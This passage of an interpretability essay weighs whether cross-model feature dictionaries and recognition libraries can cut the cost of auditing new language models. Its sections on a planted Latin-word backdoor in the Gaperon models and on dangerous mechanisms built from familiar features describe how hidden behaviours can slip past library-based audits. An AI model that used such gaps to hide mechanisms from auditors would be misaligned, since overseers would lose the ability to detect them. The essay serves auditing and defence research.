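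Researchers therefore report the variance explained, which is about 80% for that dictionary. This figure does not show how much of the computation the dictionary covers, because a feature can be essential to the output even if it accounts for very little variance.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to make two independent yes-or-no decisions about a list of binary inputs. One decision depended on a simple linear property of the inputs and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network learned to make both correctly on new inputs. But in its second-to-last layer, from which it computed both answers, the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A dictionary that captured everything in that layer except the nonlinear property would explain about 95% of the variance, but if the network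 used the dictionary's reconstruction of the layer, its decisions about the nonlinear property would be no better than chance.

Sparse autoencoders are likely to neglect such features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that training an autoencoder to minimise squared error favours high-variance features, even if the computation depends on others. Comparing an attached dictionary with a dedicated SAE may not reveal the omission, because the dictionary can reach 98% of the SAE's score while both miss the same feature.

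Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first and represent them more strongly, and the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. The bias also arises because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that don't translate into one another. Take XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two networks could compute it with these pairs of neurons:

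| Inputs $x_1, x_2$ | Network 1: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | Network 2: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Network 1 computes XOR by adding its two activations, and Network 2 by subtracting twice its second activation from its first. Network 1 has the same activations for inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and Network 2 has the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map, linear or nonlinear, can turn either network's activations into the other's. If language models behave similarly, a shared dictionary is more likely to lack complex features than simple ones.

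Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, but nobody has measured how much of a large language model's computation lies in low-variance features. The effect of a reconstruction on the model's predictions is a better test of coverage. The shared dictionary does well on this test, but Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the results are averages, which give little weight to rare tokens. Their dictionary also reads each model at a single depth, about 85% of the way through its layers, so even a perfect score at that depth wouldn't explain how the earlier layers produced those activations.

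### What matching saves

Suppose a full analysis of a new model costs 100, and running every signature costs 2. The library covers half of the model, and checking a match costs a tenth as much as analysing that part from scratch. The checks then cost 5 and the unmatched half costs 50, so the total is 2 + 5 + 50 = 57. That is a speed-up of 100/57, or 1.75. If $p$ is the share of the model that the library covers and $q$ is the cost of checking relative to full analysis, the total is

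$$T = 2 + 100pq + 100(1-p)$$

The table gives the speed-up, $100/T$, for other values:

| Share covered | No checking | Checking costs a tenth | Checking costs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 80% | 4.55 | 3.33 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 14.29 | 6.06 | 1.83 |

A library that covers half of the model can't give a speed-up above 2, even if matching and checking take no work, because the other half still takes 50 of the original 100 units of work. Checking also limits the speed-up. If each check takes a tenth of the work of a full analysis, a library that covers the whole model gives a speed-up of only 100/12, or 8.3. Better coverage helps little when checking takes a lot of work, as the right-hand column shows.

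The formula holds only if matched and unmatched parts are equally hard to analyse. A library probably matches the easier parts, since simple features recur more consistently. If the matched half would have taken only 20 of the original 100, the total becomes 2 + 2 + 80 = 84, and the speed-up falls to 1.19.

Puri and colleagues claim a much larger saving, of one to two orders of magnitude, over training and labelling an SAE for each new model. This covers only producing a labelled view of the model and leaves out any study of the remainder. The claim is plausible for that narrower task. Their alignment reached an average precision of 0.46 with 50,000 short passages (about 1.5 million tokens) and 0.49 with ten times as much text, whereas an SAE pipeline typically processes billions of tokens.

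Wu and Che report a similar contrast. They fitted the decoder for a modified Mistral on 52,622 tokens, while training a new SAE or crosscoder for it took 400 million. But the smaller figure excludes the 150 million tokens they used to train the atlas, which also required running four models on the text.

Several other costs are missing from the basic calculation:

- **Building the library.** Somebody has to train the dictionary and label and test its entries. If this costs 200 on the same scale and each new model then costs 57 instead of 100, the library pays for itself with the fifth model. A library that needs rebuilding before then loses money.
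- **Running the panel.** With Wu and Che's atlases, the analyst has to run four panel models on every text in order to study a fifth. The encoder that Ognev and colleagues fit for each new model avoids this cost.
- **Matches without a useful explanation.** Only about 17% of the latents they sampled had a label that was clear in at least one model. If a library matched half of a model but only 17% of those matches had usable labels, $p$ would be 0.085 and the speed-up about 1.06. That is a harsh reading, since their threshold was strict and a vague label can still be some help.

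### Whether a match carries its explanation

Even in software, a match provides little more than a function's name, and the explanation comes from the library's documentation. This works if the function in the program is the one the documentation describes.

A signature checks only part of that function. FLIRT's entry for `chmod`, for example, covers only the first 52 bytes. If somebody changed an instruction after those bytes, FLIRT would still name the function `chmod`. Such a change is unlikely to happen by accident in copied code, but a malware author could make one deliberately, and an analyst who skips named functions would miss it.

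Signatures for networks are also partial, and the part they don't cover is likely to differ between models even without an attacker. An induction score measures where a head attends on repeated random tokens. It doesn't measure what the head does in other kinds of text, and there is no copying process to guarantee that heads in two models behave the same way there. For features, labels transfer better than effects, which agree only moderately between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence".

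So a match can justify part of an explanation. If a latent is active on geological terms in five models, an analyst can reasonably expect the matching latent in a sixth to be active on them too, and needs only a quick check. But explaining what the sixth model does with this information requires new evidence from that model.

False matches are particularly harmful when something is new. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates every word, however badly. The French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, might become "disorientation". The editor would then assume that an article on *dépaysement* covered a familiar subject and wouldn't review it. A looser signature increases coverage, which improves the figures in the cost table, but it also produces more false matches.

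### Familiar parts in new combinations

Even if every match is correct and every explanation is true, an analyst who skips the matched parts could miss a dangerous mechanism, because a model can connect known features in a new way.

Imagine a library with three latents. Latent A is active when the user asks for medical advice, B when the user mentions a particular drug company, and D when the model writes in a reassuring tone. All three exist in older models, where nothing links A and B to D. In the new model, training has added a neuron that reads A and B and writes to D:

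$$D = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$$

If one of A and B has an activation of 1 and the other 0, D stays at 0. If both are 1, D is 1, and the model reassures the user about this company's drugs. The activation vector is then the sum of three known directions, so the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly and the remainder is zero. The new part is the neuron's weights, which a feature dictionary doesn't store.

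Software analysts can avoid this problem because the code that calls library functions is a function in its own right. A program that encrypts someone's files for ransom can do so entirely with standard library functions, but FLIRT leaves the function that calls them unnamed, so the analyst reads it. Hex-Rays also designed FLIRT to locate `main()`, where the program's own code normally begins. A language model has no equivalent of `main()`, and the weights that connect its features are spread through the same heads and neurons that a library might already have labelled.

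Searching for new connections directly is difficult because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. An atlas that takes its code from the panel has an advantage because activity in D that the panel doesn't predict goes into the remainder, like the hidden dessert promotion described earlier. A dictionary with its own encoder for the new model would only record D as active.

### A backdoor that uses known heads

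Language models with planted triggers are a realistic test of whether new behaviour can go unnoticed in familiar parts. The Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, learned a harmless backdoor in pretraining. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes them switch from English to French, and another sequence makes them switch to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) tested whether the trigger acts through the attention heads that normally determine the output language. They gave each model English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first French or German token became. They then repeated the test without triggers, comparing English text with text in the target language, and selected the ten heads with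 the largest effect in each test.

The two sets had Jaccard overlaps of 0.18 to 0.43, which means they shared between three and six of their ten heads. The overlap expected by chance was below 0.01. A library entry for language heads could therefore match several of these heads and correctly explain that they help determine the output language, but the analyst would still not know that three Latin words can activate them.

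The evidence that these heads matter is stronger for German than for French. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Ablating them had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data makes French a default for these models.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also studies the 8B model. It finds that attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of layers assemble a representation of the trigger at the last token. The signal then travels through a subspace that the model's ordinary processing of language identity doesn't interfere with, so a search for language-like representations in the middle layers would miss it.

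The findings may be compatible. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest overlap for French in layers 27 and 30 of the 8B model, well after the trigger representation had formed. The trigger could take a new route through the middle of the model and then use existing heads to change the language. If so, a library might match those heads but leave the route unmatched. Nobody has run a recognition library on these models, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also work through existing heads.

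### Rules for checking matches

Supporters of libraries can reply that analysts could rank matches by risk, test those that concern refusals, deception or private data, and check only a random sample of the rest by ablation.

Random checks are good for estimating how reliable a library is, but poor for finding every error. In the earlier example of 900 matches, nine of them false, a random sample of 100 has about a 66% chance of including at least one false match, and on average it includes only one. Even if the sample contains none, the analyst can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about 25 of the 900 are false.

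Ranking parts by risk directs effort better, but the ranking relies on the labels that are in doubt. A dangerous part with a harmless label gets a low rank, and so does a correctly labelled language head that a backdoor uses. Analysts therefore still need the random sample, even when the ranking looks sensible.

Wu and Che treat automatic labels as hypotheses and describe several ways to test them. Together with the results above, their advice suggests the following rules:

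1. **Test the label on new text.** One entry in their atlas is labelled as covering phishing, tracking and other harmful requests, and it is active on "secretly track my partner". An analyst could change this to "track my parcel" and see whether the activity stops.
2. **Confirm that the new model has the feature.** Wu and Che give each model a support score for each latent, based on the length of its decoder direction. The scores have to be compared within a model. For four example entries in one atlas, Qwen's are all between 0.12 and 0.15 and OLMo's between 0.73 and 0.77, so a low score for Qwen may reflect the model more than the feature.
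3. **Intervene in both directions.** Strengthening Llama's latent for American exceptionalism changed its answers, but Anthropic reports that suppressing it had no notable effect. The latent can produce the behaviour, but there is little evidence that the model normally relies on it.
4. **Intervene while the model is writing.** When Wu and Che suppressed a planted objective only while the model read the prompt, the objective still appeared every time, even at four times the strength that removed it during writing. An analyst who tested only the prompt would have wrongly concluded that the latents had no effect.
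5. **Measure the effect on unrelated tasks.** As the overlapping task circuits showed, a drop on the expected task alone doesn't confirm a match.

Testing a label on a few altered sentences takes little work, but running a full set of interventions on each match could make checking nearly as much work as a new analysis. An analyst can realistically apply the last three rules to only a minority of matches.

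### Whether the remainder is small and intelligible

The remainder looks larger or smaller depending on how researchers measure it. The SAE that Wu and Che trained on the unmodified Mistral's remainder had 2,939 latents in use, and the one for Qwen had 6,723. Those counts equal only 4% and 10% of the 65,536 latents in each atlas, but the atlases left 59% and 73% of the variance unexplained.

Neither count is a full count of new mechanisms. Wu and Che limited each of these SAEs to 8,192 latents. They also trained on about 870,000 token positions for Mistral and 2 million for Qwen, so the training data may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

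Even so, the counts indicate how much work is involved, since none of these latents has an inherited label. If a person needed five minutes to interpret each one, Qwen's would take 560 hours for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Ranking the latents shortens the work only if the analyst already has an idea of what to look for.

The unmatched part may also be harder to understand than the rest of the model. Lampinen and colleagues found that the variance from a nonlinear feature tends to spread over more dimensions than the variance from a linear one, in patterns that differ between networks trained on the same task. If that holds for language models, the unmatched part will contain a disproportionate share of complex features, mixed with ordinary reconstruction error. The planted objectives, with their distinctive vocabulary, were a much easier test.

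### The cases for and against relying on a library

Puri and colleagues think the main advantage is that the work of building one good atlas can serve many models. Without such an atlas, detailed interpretation might not happen for most new models, and an imperfect library would still be better than no analysis.

Wu and Che add that an auditor who finds a worrying behaviour needs to know whether it is common to most models, shared within one family or specific to this model, because the remedies differ. An SAE trained on a single model doesn't allow this comparison, but a dictionary shared across many models does. A shared dictionary can also show what a model lacks. If a panel of vetted models has features for recognising harmful requests and the new model represents them only weakly, a safety mechanism may be missing or altered. An analyst who studied only the unmatched part would not find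 this, because a missing mechanism would not appear there.

Anthropic makes the most direct case for concentrating on what is new. It argues that programmers reviewing an update read the 50 lines that changed rather than all million lines, and that human-written safety tests can cover only risks someone has already thought of. It also compares an auditor to the editor of an encyclopedia's new edition, for whom the added sections are "the only place new errors could have been introduced".

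That comparison works best for a new version of a well-studied model. The unchanged lines of a program are identical to lines that somebody has already reviewed, but the matched parts of a separately trained model only resemble parts that somebody has studied. Even in a program, a changed line can pass new values to an unchanged function. The Latin trigger seems to use the language heads in this way.

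That experiment is the best evidence against skipping matched parts. Lasnier and colleagues argue that if backdoors work through a model's normal mechanisms, methods that look for unusual activations can miss them. A risky mechanism shared by the whole reference panel would also be in a matched part. But the overlap in the Gaperon models is only partial, and the trigger's separate route through the middle layers might well show up as unmatched.

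Lasnier and colleagues also suggest that analysts can monitor known heads instead of skipping them, watching for unexpected activity in those that control a sensitive behaviour. A recognition library could greatly reduce the work by finding these heads in each new model. Ablating these heads would be a poor defence, because the model also needs them for ordinary language.
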